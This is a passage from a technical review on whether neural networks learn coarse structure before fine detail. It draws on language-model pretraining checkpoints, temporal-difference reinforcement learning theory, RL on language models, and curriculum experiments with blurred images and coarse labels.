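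Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters five times and sampled its output during training. The table combines their results with those of Belrose and colleagues for Pythia.

| Model | Stage | Training step | Tokens seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 99.8% of output tokens are "the", commas or full stops | 100 | 3.3 million |
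| Same | Predictions are closest to single-token frequencies | About 1,000 | 33 million |
| Same | Completions are generally coherent sentences | 10,000 | 330 million |
| Pythia, 14 million to 12 billion | Loss on random text reaches its first low | 64–256 | 130–510 million |
| Same | Loss on random text stops rising | About 1,024 | 2 billion |

At step 1,000, the GPT-2 models had moved on to repeating common phrases, and 86.5% of their completions contained "of the first". Their predictions then most closely matched the frequencies of two-token sequences, followed by three-, four- and five-token sequences in turn. Pythia reached its early stages in fewer steps but after more text, because each of its steps used about 60 times as many tokens. Step numbers are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the model and the amount of data per step.

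In these records, models move past the coarse stage but keep part of what they learned in it. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched frozen, trained models for a small set of weights that predicts each token from the one before it. The set had to reproduce two-token frequencies with almost all the other weights set to zero. In the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, 0.17% of the weights outside the token representations were enough to reproduce these frequencies with a correlation of 0.96.

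This subnetwork is also present later in training. When Chang and Bergen repeated the search at different checkpoints, small subnetworks matched the two-token frequencies best at about step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the whole model's predictions had come closest to them. With 500,000 weights, the correlation was 0.949 at step 4,000 and 0.919 at the end of training (step 143,000). Chang and Bergen suggest that later training partly reuses these weights for subtler predictions, which would be closer to refining what the model learned early than to erasing it.

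Searching for a subnetwork can partly create it, because choosing which weights to keep is a kind of training. Chang and Bergen found subnetworks with high correlations even in untrained models, particularly when they supplied token representations from trained ones. Removing the subnetwork from a fully trained model gives stronger evidence. The model then produced incoherent text that repeated a single common token, whereas removing the same number of random weights had almost no effect. Fully trained models therefore still depend on weights that make the simplest predictions.

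### Protein structures

OpenFold is an open-source version of AlphaFold2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. According to the review *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design*, separate training runs of OpenFold tended to progress similarly, first learning a one-dimensional representation of the structure. Biderman and colleagues report that the model seems to learn the spatial dimensions one after another. The shapes predicted by its early checkpoints are close to the lower-dimensional projections of the final prediction that keep the most variation in the atoms' positions.

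If the variance of the atoms' positions is 16 along a protein's longest axis, 4 along the next and 1 along the shortest, a line along the longest axis captures 76% of the total variance, and a plane through the two longest axes captures 95%. Learning the dimensions from longest to shortest resembles the behaviour of deep linear networks, which learn the strongest patterns first. Biderman and colleagues leave open which theory of simplicity bias, if any, could have predicted this order.

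### Simple patterns or common ones

As Biderman and colleagues point out, networks that seem to prefer simple patterns may only be learning common ones first. In language, simple and common patterns overlap partly because a sequence of words cannot occur more often than any shorter sequence inside it. For example, "of the first" cannot occur more often than "of the", and "of the" cannot occur more often than "of". The order in which language models match these frequencies therefore fits either explanation.

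Chang, Tu and Bergen provide some support for the role of frequency. They tracked predictions of a million tokens in context and found that a token's frequency accounted for 76% of the variation in when the models learned to predict it. Adding the token's probability given the previous four tokens explained only another 0.1%. But this result follows partly from their definition of learning, which counted a token as learned when the model had closed half of the gap between random guessing and its best prediction. For a very common word, a model may close half of the gap by learning only the word's overall frequency and nothing about its context.

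Image data raise the same problem. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that classifiers learned a wave in the labels more easily when the wave depended on the broad light and dark areas of an image than when it depended on fine texture. Natural images vary most in those broad areas, so the training data contain more information about them. The researchers also suggest that the networks' design may favour broad areas whatever the data, but they leave the cause open.

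OpenFold suggests another explanation, which is that networks may first learn whatever contributes most to the loss, either because it occurs often or because each error is large. Every protein has three dimensions, so the longest is no more common than the others, but getting it wrong may produce a larger error.

Separating the effects of simplicity and frequency requires varying them independently. An experimenter could train a network on an artificial language in which some tokens depend only on the previous token and others on a combination of the previous three. The experimenter would control how often each rule applies and how often each case of a rule occurs, because a three-token rule usually has many more cases to learn. If simplicity matters in itself, the network should learn the one-token rule first even when the frequencies are equal. If only frequency matters, it should learn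 the three-token rule first whenever that rule's cases are more common.

Researchers have run simpler versions of this experiment on small networks. Rahaman and colleagues used slow and fast waves that were equally common, because every training point contained both. Shah and colleagues used a simple feature that was no more common than the complex ones. Both found that networks favoured the simple option. However, Basri, Galun and colleagues showed that denser data can make up for a higher frequency. Simplicity and how common a pattern is in the data therefore both matter in small networks. The checkpoint studies do not separate these two effects in large models, because those models trained on natural data, and Biderman and colleagues still treated the matter as unresolved in 2026.

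### Order without dependence

Checkpoints show the order in which abilities appear, but not whether the early ones cause or constrain the later ones. Chang, Tu and Bergen argue that some abilities depend on others. They found that a model's loss on a particular token often changed suddenly, and at similar points in training runs with different starting weights and data order. A token's learning curve in one run was typically closer to its own curve in another run than to those of 99.93% of the other tokens. Since neither chance nor data order could explain this, they inferred that models can acquire some abilities only after reaching a particular state.

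In deep linear networks, weak patterns appear late and suddenly even when learning the strong ones does not help the network learn them. Sudden, repeatable changes therefore do not show that later stages depend on earlier ones.

Michaelov and colleagues suggest that any system trained to predict the next word may inevitably pass through the stages they observed. Even if it does, the later stages might not depend on the early ones, since both could follow separately from the same data and objective. Removing the two-token subnetwork from a finished model shows that the model uses it to make predictions, but not that the model had to learn it first.

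To test for dependence, researchers have to change the early stage and see what happens later. For example, they could set a model's starting outputs to match the token frequencies, then check whether it learned token pairs sooner, later or at the same time. Biderman and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), who changed when language models developed an internal representation of syntax. The experiment confirmed that this representation caused a later jump in the models' grammatical ability.

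Other early structures may be leftovers. Some neurons respond only to particular output classes, and researchers once hoped that these would explain how networks make decisions. According to Biderman and colleagues, later work found that such neurons harm performance, and Ranadive and colleagues (2023) traced them to early training. An early structure can therefore help later learning or persist after it has stopped being useful, and we cannot tell which from when it appeared in training.

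## Reinforcement learning: when fine detail is fitted first

When an agent learns from reward, its training data change as its policy changes. In temporal-difference learning, its targets also change with its own estimates. Even under a fixed policy, the states in one run are correlated because each depends on the one before. Training on its own estimates is enough by itself to reverse the usual order and make the agent learn fine detail before coarse structure.

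### Estimates built on estimates

Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, derived the reversal for the simplest kind of value function, a table with one entry per state. Changing one entry doesn't affect the others, so a table has no smoothness bias of its own, and any order in which it learns coarse and fine structure must come from the training method.

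They held the policy fixed. Let V be the table of estimates, R the rewards, and P the matrix that gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state. On average, temporal-difference learning changes the table at the rate

dV/dt = R + γPV − V.

The true values V* satisfy V* = R + γPV*, so the error e = V − V* follows

de/dt = −(e − γPe).

This equation splits into modes, as in the kernel theory, but here they are the eigenvectors of P. Multiplying a pattern by P replaces its value at each state with its average value over the next states. If the pattern hardly changes from one state to the next, this average is close to the original value, and the eigenvalue λ is near 1. If the pattern changes sign at every step, λ is −1. The error in mode i shrinks as exp(−(1 − γλᵢ)t), which gives the following times for γ = 0.99.

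| Component | λ | Rate | Time to cut the error to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same in every state | 1 | 0.01 | 461 |
| No relation between successive states | 0 | 1 | 4.6 |
| Changes sign at every step | −1 | 1.99 | 2.3 |

The table learns the roughest component 199 times as fast as the smoothest. Suppose every estimate is too low by 1. The target r + γV(s′) is too low by 0.99, so the estimate and its target differ by only 0.01, and training corrects the error slowly. If the errors instead alternate between +1 and −1 from one state to the next, an estimate that is 1 too high has a target that is 0.99 too low, so the two differ by 1.99 and training corrects the error quickly.

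An agent can avoid the problem by waiting until the end of an episode and using the total reward it received as the target. With these Monte Carlo targets, every component of the table has a rate of 1. By comparison, temporal-difference learning at most doubles the speed of fine detail, so it reverses the order mainly by slowing down the coarse structure. The effect is weaker when the agent gives less weight to the distant future. With γ = 0.9, the ratio between the fastest and slowest rates falls from 199 to 19.

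The reversal can also be explained in terms of rewards. If the table starts at zero, the first full round of updates can add only the immediate rewards, the second adds rewards one step further away, and so on. Nearby rewards produce sharp differences between successive states, so these differences are learned before the overall level of the values, which depends on rewards hundreds of steps ahead.

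Lyle and colleagues illustrated this with MountainCar, a standard task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The true values were mostly smooth, with one sharp cliff. A table trained to predict them by temporal-difference learning still learned the components with negative eigenvalues faster than the 25 smoothest.

"Smooth" here means changing gradually from one moment to the next, which can differ from changing gradually with what the agent observes. For example, when a video game character walks through a door to a new level, two successive frames look quite different. Lyle and colleagues expect the two kinds of smoothness to agree in most tasks.

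### A smooth network with rough targets

For a very wide network, the kernel K multiplies the whole right-hand side of the equation for V, so the speed of learning depends on K and P together. In general, one cannot work out the combined modes from the modes of K and P separately, but doing so is easy when the two matrices share the same modes.

Suppose 50 states form a ring and the agent steps left or right at random. The modes of P are waves around the ring, and a wave with k cycles has λ = cos(2πk/50). Suppose also that the eigenvalues of K fall as 1/k², roughly as they did for Basri and colleagues' networks on a circle. With γ = 0.99, the rates are as follows.

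| Cycles around the ring | Table, temporal-difference targets | Network, fixed targets | Network, temporal-difference targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | 1 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.0080 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.0069 |
| 20 | 1.80 | 0.0025 | 0.0045 |

The network still learns low-frequency waves first, but it learns the lowest-frequency wave in the table only 4 times as fast as the highest-frequency one, compared with 400 times as fast on fixed targets. If the eigenvalues of K fell as 1/k, the rates in the last column would rise with frequency, from 0.018 to 0.090, and the network would learn fine detail first. Whether coarse structure or fine detail comes first depends on the network, the task and the discount factor.

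Bordelon, Masset and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning*, reached a similar conclusion for networks with fixed features and a fixed policy. In their theory, how fast each mode is learned depends on how the features vary across states and how they correlate from one moment to the next. The theory also includes the noise from seeing only a few episodes at a time. With a constant learning rate η and B episodes per update, the error in the values stops falling at a level proportional to ηγ²/B, even if the features could represent the true values exactly. This floor disappears in supervised learning, where γ = 0. An agent may therefore never finish refining its estimates unless its learning rate falls over time.

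The two biases can also make training unstable. Lyle and colleagues simulated a ring of 50 states with a reward at state 25 and an agent that always moved forward. They updated only the values of states 1 to 40. With γ = 0.99, kernels that spread each update widely made the estimates grow without limit under temporal-difference learning, but not with Monte Carlo targets. Very narrow kernels were stable and fitted the trained states, but predicted zero everywhere else. Generalising widely is risky when the targets are themselves generalised estimates, but a network that treats each state separately learns nothing about states it has not visited.

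### Agents that learn state by state

In real agents, features change during training, so these equations are only a guide. Lyle and colleagues argue that fitting non-smooth targets early pushes a network towards features that treat each state separately. In one test, they first trained networks on high-frequency functions, then on a smoother value function. The networks predicted badly at states between the training states, apparently because the early training on detail had affected how they learned the value function.

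To measure the effect in full agents, they used update rank. They took a sample of the agent's experiences, made one training step on each separately, and recorded how much each step changed the estimate for every sampled state. The update rank is roughly the number of independent patterns in these changes. It is 1 if every step changes all the states in the same proportions, and for a table it equals the number of states.

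On Atari games, the update rank of a standard value-based agent started low. In games with frequent rewards, it rose well above that level within about 5 million frames, so the trained network generalised less between states than a random one. Agents that received no reward, and therefore had no detailed values to fit, kept a low rank.

Lyle and colleagues then compared value networks with policy networks on ProcGen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. One of the two methods they tested, DAAC, trains the policy and the value function in separate networks. Early in training, its value network had a markedly higher update rank than the policy networks in every game. In several games, a policy network separate from the value function also had a lower early rank than one shared with it. These results fit the theory but are indirect evidence for it, because update rank measures how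 widely a network generalises, not which frequencies it learned first.

Distillation, in which a fresh network learns to imitate a trained one, reduced the problem. Networks distilled from ProcGen agents generalised to new levels at least as well as the originals, and in five games they scored clearly better there. On Atari, networks trained to copy the original agent's actions nearly matched its score in three of four games, and small changes to the image altered their choices less often than the original's.

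The gain may not be due only to avoiding rough early targets. The fresh network also learns from a fixed target, which Lyle and colleagues count as part of the explanation, and it escapes the primacy bias, the lasting effect of overfitting to an agent's first experiences. Under each of these explanations, though, the original network's earlier training had left it worse at generalising than its behaviour on familiar levels suggested. A single network shaped through many stages of reward would also carry its earlier training with it.

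### Value functions with too much detail

Yang, Ajay and Agrawal (2022) found the opposite problem in *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation*, where value networks missed fine detail. In their artificial task, the state is a number between 0 and 1, and the reward equals that number. Each of two actions moves the agent to a new state according to a random zigzag line with ten corners. After 400 epochs, a network with four layers of 400 units still missed much of the detail in the optimal value function.

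The same network also missed the detail when Yang and colleagues trained it directly on the true values, so temporal-difference learning was not the cause. Making the network three times as deep did not help, but training it for 2,000 epochs did. The network could therefore represent the function but was slow to learn it, as the theory of spectral bias predicts. When they replaced the first layer with Fourier features like those Tancik and colleagues used on images, 400 epochs were enough.

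The fine detail in this task comes from rewards far in the future. Two nearby states can lead to different places after one move, and to places further apart after several, so their future rewards have less and less in common. As the agent's horizon lengthened, or as the discount factor γ rose from 0.1 to 0.99, high frequencies made up more of the true value function.

This can be reconciled with Lyle and colleagues' account, in which distant rewards supply the smooth part of the values, because the two groups measure smoothness differently. Lyle and colleagues compare each state with the next state in time, while Yang and colleagues compare states that are close in position. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, true values can range from 0 to 100. But if each action has only one possible outcome, V(s) = r + 0.99V(s′), so the values of successive states can differ by at most 1,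 and the value function is smooth in time even if it is jagged across positions.

A component of the value function that is smooth in time but jagged in position is slow to learn, because errors in it produce only small temporal-difference errors and the network is slow to fit jagged functions. The coarse-first order of supervised learning therefore does not carry over directly to value functions, since smoothness in time slows learning while smoothness in position speeds it up.

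Yang and colleagues also tested Fourier features on simulated robots. On a running task for a four-legged robot, agents with these features needed a sixth as many updates to match ordinary agents. The features also made training more stable. Value-based agents usually compute their targets from a slowly changing copy of the value network, which keeps the targets steady. Without this copy, ordinary networks failed on every task, while networks with Fourier features lost only a little performance on seven out of eight tasks.

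The features improve stability because they make updates more local. Yang and colleagues cite a theorem that guarantees convergence if updates to other states affect each state's estimate much less than its own updates do. If the agent visits all states equally often, the combined effect of updates to the other states must be less than (1 − γ)/(1 + γ) times the effect of the state's own updates, which is 1/199 for γ = 0.99. Training can succeed without meeting this strict condition, but the condition favours the same state-by-state learning that Lyle and colleagues linked to poor performance on new levels. Yang and colleagues measured learning speed and performance on the task the agent trained on, where local updates have an advantage.

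Too much capacity for detail can slow learning even on the training task. Yazdannik, Tayefi and Sanisales (2025), in *Beyond ReLU*, replaced the raw input to value networks with polynomials of that input. With polynomials up to degree 4, their agent scored 348 at balancing a pole on a cart, but with degree 8 it scored only 144. An ordinary network scored 251. On MountainCar, all the polynomial versions learned nearly three times as fast as the ordinary network. Each version had only three runs, but the results suggest that the best amount of detail varies with the task.

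### Building in simplicity on purpose

In *SimBa*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) improved agents by strengthening the bias that Yang and colleagues had weakened. Their network rescales each input to a standard range, keeps a direct linear path from input to output, and rescales its internal signals. To measure its simplicity bias, they drew random starting weights 100 times, calculated the network's output on a grid of 90,000 inputs, and found the average frequency of the result. A lower average meant a higher simplicity score.

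Designs with a stronger bias towards simple functions did better on difficult tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs. Compared with a plain network, adding the linear path raised the average return by 50 points, adding the internal rescaling raised it by 150, and using all the components raised it by 550. When Lee and colleagues enlarged the networks from about 0.1 million to 17 million parameters, agents with plain networks got worse, while those with the new design improved.

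Both teams used the same learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, on tasks from the same collection, so the algorithm and tasks are unlikely to explain why their results differ. A likely explanation is that they started from opposite problems. Yang and colleagues kept the network's size the same and wanted to reduce the number of updates, conditions in which a network underfits. Lee and colleagues made the networks much larger, which raises the risk of overfitting. Neither study varied network size and Fourier features together, which would test this explanation directly.

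The simplicity score is measured on untrained networks, so it does not show which parts of a value function SimBa learns first. SimBa may help for other reasons, since rescaling the signals inside a network can stabilize training regardless of how it affects the frequencies the network learns. Rescaling the inputs may even make some fine detail easier to learn, because it stretches inputs that normally vary over a narrow range.

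### Policies trained directly on reward

Some methods adjust the policy directly from the rewards it earns and need no value estimates as targets. The calculation for tables of values does not apply to them, but they have a different difficulty because a poor policy may almost never earn a reward.

*RL Perceptron* (Patel, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a model of this situation that is simple enough to solve exactly. In each episode, a "student" makes T yes-or-no decisions, each by adding up weighted inputs. A "teacher" with different weights defines the correct decisions, which the student never sees. In the basic version, the student receives a reward at the end of the episode only if all T decisions were correct.

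If ρ is the overlap between the two sets of weights, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical directions, the chance of a correct decision is

p = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π.

The student starts at ρ = 0 with p = 1/2, so for T = 13 it initially earns a reward in about one episode in 8,192. Learning speed contains the factor p^(T − 1), so the student improves very slowly at first, then quickly as rewards become more frequent. Even at ρ = 0.9, when 86% of its decisions are correct, it completes only 13% of episodes. Ordinary supervised training of the same student has no initial plateau.

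A more lenient reward shortens the plateau. If 10 correct decisions out of 13 are enough, random guessing succeeds in 4.6% of episodes, 378 times as often as under the strict rule. But the lenient reward reinforces up to three wrong decisions in a successful episode, and the student ends up less accurate. Patel and colleagues found the same trade-off in a video game in which the agent had to dodge projectiles for a set time. Agents with more lives learned faster but finished with worse policies than agents with one life.

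Penalising failure also sped up early learning, but a large penalty could trap the student permanently at low accuracy. The best schedule that Patel and colleagues calculated starts with short episodes and lengthens them as the student improves. This partly supports starting with an easier reward and making it stricter, although the benefit is unrelated to spectral bias. The student's policy is a single linear rule with no separate coarse and fine parts, and the easier stage helps because it produces more rewards to learn from. The model also leaves out a central feature of reinforcement learning, since the student's decisions do not affect what it sees next.

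### What language models learn first from reward

Language models have already learned from large amounts of text when reinforcement learning begins. The order of learning is therefore mostly the order in which the reward makes existing abilities reliable. Developers often have a model attempt the same problem many times, check the answers with a program, and reinforce the attempts that scored above the group's average.

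Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, studied eight models, mainly on mathematics. They separated "planning" phrases, such as a suggestion to try another approach, from "execution", meaning everything else, including calculation and formatting. To find planning phrases automatically, they grouped phrases of three to five words by meaning and kept the groups that occurred in the most solutions.

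Early in training, the models quickly became more confident in execution. The variety of their planning phrases then grew over a longer period, while their answers became longer and more accurate. If the plan is the coarse part of a solution and the arithmetic is the fine part, this reverses the coarse-to-fine order of the sculpting picture. Wang and colleagues attribute the order to the reward, since one arithmetic error can ruin a solution whatever its plan.

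The evidence for two phases has limits. Confidence and variety are not the same as skill, and the first phase was short or absent in stronger models, which presumably already made few slips. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) presents this result alongside one by Tan and colleagues, who found that a model's early layers tend to explore while its top layers refine. That finding concerns the order of layers from input to output, so it does not show that exploration comes earlier in training.

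In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models to combine three or four given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. They made every type of solution about equally common in the training data, so a model could not learn one type first just because it occurred more often. The checkpoint studies of language models trained on natural text could not rule out this effect of frequency.

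The models learned balanced solutions, which combine two pairs of numbers, before lopsided ones. The hardest were solutions such as A/(B − C/D), in which the model must write "A divided by" before working out the bracket. At the end of training, the smallest model's division solutions were correct 88% of the time when balanced, 77% when the complicated part came first and 61% when it came last. Training on worked solutions instead of rewards produced a different order. This is direct evidence that the order found in supervised learning need not hold when training with rewards, at least for skills of this kind.

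Park and colleagues found a similar preference in a model that writes computer-checked mathematical proofs. Proofs with the harder part last made up 35% of its supervised training examples but only 29% of the proofs it wrote for the same problems after reinforcement learning. The comparison covers only the start and end of reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show the order in which the model's behaviour changed in between.

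The order differs under reward partly because a model can learn only from successes it already produces. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, a group of eight attempts has a 57% chance of containing at least one success. If it solves the problem one time in a thousand, that chance falls to 0.8%, and when every attempt in a group fails, there is nothing to reinforce. How early a skill is learned then depends more on the model's current chance of success than on whether the skill is coarse or fine.

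*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) examines training on problems of several lengths at once. In its analysis, when difficulty rises gradually, progress on each length raises success on the next above chance, and the model improves steadily. When the gaps in difficulty are large, the model must almost perfect the easier problems before it makes any progress on the harder ones, so there is a long plateau followed by a sudden jump.

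Training on easier problems can also help a model learn one it initially cannot solve. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) describes a model that could not solve the hardest version of a search task on branching paths. After training on an equal mixture of four versions, it solved all of them. The paper suggests that the easy versions taught reusable skills, such as following a branch to its end and then backtracking, which left the model fewer possibilities to search. The mixture stayed the same throughout training, so the model went from easy to hard without the designer staging the tasks.

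An easily earned reward can also keep a model from improving. Park and colleagues gave a reward of 0.1 for a correctly formatted answer and another 0.9 if the answer was correct. Small models often learned to earn the 0.1 and made no further progress. Comparing more attempts per problem made this less common at first, and the models needed harder and more varied puzzles to start improving again.

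## Experiments that show a network coarse data or labels first

Experimenters can isolate the effect of one training stage more easily in supervised learning than in reinforcement learning, because they can change the first stage, keep everything after it the same and compare the finished networks. Such experiments are relevant to the fourth premise of the sculpting picture, that later training refines what earlier training built.

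### Blurred images first

In biology, a critical period is a window in which a temporary loss of sensory input can do lasting damage. For example, a kitten with one eye covered early in life can permanently lose vision in that eye. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) looked for the same effect in image classifiers. To remove small details, they shrank each 32 × 32 CIFAR10 photograph to 8 × 8 pixels and enlarged it again. After a first stage on these blurred images, every network trained on sharp images for 160 epochs, the same number as a network that had never seen blurred ones.

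Networks recovered if the blur ended early enough. If it lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error rate was much higher, up to three times normal. In a second test, the blur always lasted 40 epochs but began at different times. It did the most damage when it began around epoch 30, while accuracy was still rising quickly, and almost none when it began late.

Other early disruptions did less harm than blur. Networks that first trained on upside-down photographs, or on sharp photographs with the class labels swapped, soon caught up. Even training first on random noise did less damage. Achille and colleagues suggest that blurred images carry enough information to teach the network, wrongly, that there is no fine structure.

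The critical period also appeared with a constant learning rate, though it lasted longer, so a falling learning rate alone can't explain the damage. In the main experiment, the rate fell by 3% per epoch, to about 5% of its starting value after 100 epochs. The critical period also appeared with the Adam optimiser, a different image network and handwritten digits. The damage was greater in deeper networks.

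The damage was visible in the first layer, where many filters normally respond to fine detail. After a long blurred stage these filters were smooth, and stayed smooth during the sharp stage. Achille and colleagues also estimated how strongly the output depended on each layer's weights. Blur shifted this dependence from the middle layers to the top ones, and ending the blur late did not shift it back. The affected networks also relied on more information in their weights overall. Blur had made the task harder, and Achille and colleagues attribute the extra information to memorising labels that the networks could no longer infer from the images.

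Vogelsang and colleagues argued in 2018 that newborns' blurry eyesight helps them learn to recognise faces, and supported this with neural network simulations. Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019), in *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima*, objected that those simulations tested networks at several resolutions, which favours networks trained that way. They found no advantage in starting with blurred images when they used a method they considered fairer.

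### A simpler first task does no harm

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) showed in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* that deep linear networks also have critical periods. They used matrix completion, in which the network is given some entries of a 100 × 100 table and must predict the rest, much as a film service predicts ratings. When the starting weights are small, deep linear networks tend to find a table of low rank (few independent patterns) that fits the known entries, and this is usually the right table.

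Kleinman and colleagues trained networks to predict the missing entries in one table and then in a second table of rank 5, with 2,000 known entries in each. A long first stage on a more complex table, of rank 10, made a three-layer network worse at the second task, but a first stage on a table of rank 2 or rank 5 did no harm.

With so few known entries, many tables fit them. A network that has already learned ten patterns can fit the new entries without getting rid of the extra patterns. If the first stage ended before the network had learned many patterns, the network still found a rank-5 solution. With 3,000 or 4,000 known entries the damage disappeared, because the leftover patterns no longer fit the data.

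An incomplete first stage could also do harm, even when all its data was correct. Kleinman and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 entries of a table, then on all 1,500. A long first stage made the predictions of deeper networks worse, but not those of a network with a single layer of weights. The single-layer result agrees with the staged-target derivation for fixed features, in which an early stage does not affect the final result if the final stage includes all of the early stage's data. But that network never learned to predict missing entries, so it is not an example to follow.

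These results suggest that blur may do damage because a network that memorises blurred photographs one by one learns something more complex than the final task needs, as the network that started with ten patterns did. This is a conjecture, since nobody measured the rank of the blurred task.

Another of Kleinman and colleagues' experiments is less relevant to staged training because it introduced a defect that an ordinary early stage of training doesn't have. They temporarily blocked learning in one of two parallel pathways, and the other pathway took over all the features, although the network's final outputs were the same. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) attributes this to competition between the pathways after the defect was introduced.

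### Low frequencies first, to save computing

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2022), in *EfficientTrain*, removed fine detail from the training images early in training with almost no loss of accuracy. They first checked what a network learns first without this change by training DeiT-Small, a transformer, on ImageNet-1K, a set of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They tested it on images with only low frequencies and on images with only high frequencies, choosing the filters so that the finished network scored 71.3% on both. At epoch 20, it scored 46.9% on the low-frequency images and 23.9% on the high-frequency ones.

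They then imposed this order by training on low-frequency images for part of the 300 epochs and on the originals for the rest. The table gives the final accuracy, which was 80.3% with ordinary training.

| Epochs on filtered images | Strong filter | Medium filter | Mild filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 75 | 80.3% | 80.4% | 80.6% |
| First 150 | 80.1% | 80.2% | 80.6% |
| First 225 | 79.4% | 80.2% | 80.5% |
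| All 300 | 78.3% | 79.6% | 80.0% |

Leaving out fine detail for half of training lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The bottom row helps to explain why the drop was so small. A network trained only on strongly filtered images still reached 78.3%, so these images kept enough information for the network to learn real patterns and have less need to memorise them. The much larger training set may also have helped, as having more known entries did in matrix completion.

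The practical benefit is speed, because an image without high frequencies fits into fewer pixels. The final schedule used images 160 pixels wide for 180 epochs, 192 pixels wide for 60 and the full 224 for the last 60. If computation is proportional to the number of pixels, this schedule needs about 65% of the usual amount, a 1.5-fold reduction, which matches what Wang and colleagues measured. Across 16 networks, final accuracy was between 0.1 points lower and 0.8 points higher than with ordinary training. The schedule also began with weaker random distortions of the images, which can raise accuracy by itself, so the small gains may not come from the low frequencies.

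The improved schedule in *EfficientTrain++* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) uses images only 96 pixels wide for the first 20% of the training computation. These have less than a fifth as many pixels as the originals, so the same computation covers about five times as many images. The schedule made training 1.5 to 3 times as fast without reducing accuracy.

In *Curriculum by Smoothing*, Sinha, Garg and Larochelle (2020) applied a Gaussian blur to the output of every convolutional layer instead of to the images. They gradually reduced the blur during training, to suppress noise from untrained weights. On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 67.9% to 71.0% for ResNet18 and from 63.5% to 66.0% for a 16-layer network.

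Part of the gain from smoothing may come from a weak baseline, in which case a better training recipe could have produced it without smoothing. On CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Sinha and colleagues' ResNet18 reached 62.4% accuracy with ordinary training and 65.4% with smoothing. The same type of network reached 76.1% with ordinary training in Stretcu, Platanios and colleagues' *Coarse-to-Fine Curriculum Learning* (2021).

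### Coarse labels before fine ones

Training with a broad reward is more like training on coarse labels than training on blurred inputs, because a broad reward usually removes detail from the criterion for success and leaves the agent's observations intact.

Stretcu and colleagues first taught networks to tell broad groups of classes apart, then smaller groups, and finally the individual classes. The network had an output for every class throughout. In the coarse stages the loss was

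L = −log(sum of the probabilities of all classes in the correct group),

so calling an oak a willow cost nothing if both were in the group of trees. A network that satisfies the final labels also satisfies the coarse ones, which means that the later stages never penalise what the earlier ones taught.

The coarse stages took about 5–10% of training. They ended at the epoch by which an ordinary network would have reached 90% of its best accuracy. On CIFAR100, the method raised accuracy by 3.3 points for a small network that normally scored 35.9%, by 1.1 points for ResNet18 and by 2.2 points for a 50-layer network. ResNet18 gained 4.6 points with a fifth of the training data, but close to zero on a different dataset with 200 classes.

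The gain in accuracy depended on which classes were grouped together. On an artificial set of coloured shapes, with 500 training images per class, grouping similar classes raised accuracy from 39% to 55%. Random groups made almost no difference, and groups of dissimilar classes lowered accuracy by about 4 points. Stretcu and colleagues found the similar classes by examining a network already trained on the fine labels. Most of the resulting groups would make sense to a person, but some put lamps with cups, or skyscrapers with rockets. A designer who groups behaviours by meaning could therefore choose groups that do not suit the network, which is the concern behind the third premise.

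The order of the labels also mattered. When the small network trained on all levels of labels at once, it gained only 0.7 points on CIFAR100. This is some of the best evidence for coarse-first training, because both versions used the same labels and differed mainly in when they used them.

A much longer coarse stage had the opposite effect. In *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity*, Hong, Cui and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on ImageNet-21k, which has about ten times as many images as ImageNet-1K, and then on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K. They varied only how fine the first-stage labels were.

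| Classes in the first stage | Final accuracy on 1,000 classes |
|---|---|
| 21,843 | 82.5% |
| 5,995 | 81.3% |
| 2,281 | 80.3% |
| 519 | 77.5% |
| 160 | 75.5% |
| 38 | 72.8% |
| No first stage | 77.9% |

With 38 broad classes, the extra images left the network 5 points worse than one trained with no first stage. This shows that a coarse first stage can use a lot of data without preparing a network for the fine task. The damage may not be permanent, since the second stage may have been too short to make up for the poor start.

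Hong and colleagues explain this with a model of images that contain two kinds of feature. When the task is to tell cats from dogs, for example, a common feature such as ear shape marks nearly all cats, while rarer features mark particular breeds. If a class has 100 equally large breeds, each breed's feature appears in only 1% of its images. Hong and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a two-layer network trained with coarse labels learns the common feature well but practically never learns the rare ones. It then often fails on images that lack the common feature. With breed labels, the same network learns both kinds. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) describes relying only on common features as a shortcut that coarse labels allow.

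The proof overstates the effect by design, since all the training images contain the common feature. Finer labels are also not always better. Hong and colleagues had networks sort photographs of plants and animals into 11 broad groups, and found that error first fell and then rose as the first-stage labels became finer. At the extreme, where every photograph has its own label, a network has to learn accidental details. Random labels gave the worst results of the groupings they tried.

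### Easy examples first

An experimenter can also start with examples that are easy for the network and add harder ones later. Easy photographs still contain fine detail, so this tests the effect of imposed order more than the effect of coarse data. Wu and colleagues found almost no benefit from easy-first training under standard conditions. They also ran a control in which the training set grew in the same way but with examples added in random order. The control did as well as the easy-first version, so any small benefit came from the changing size of the training set.

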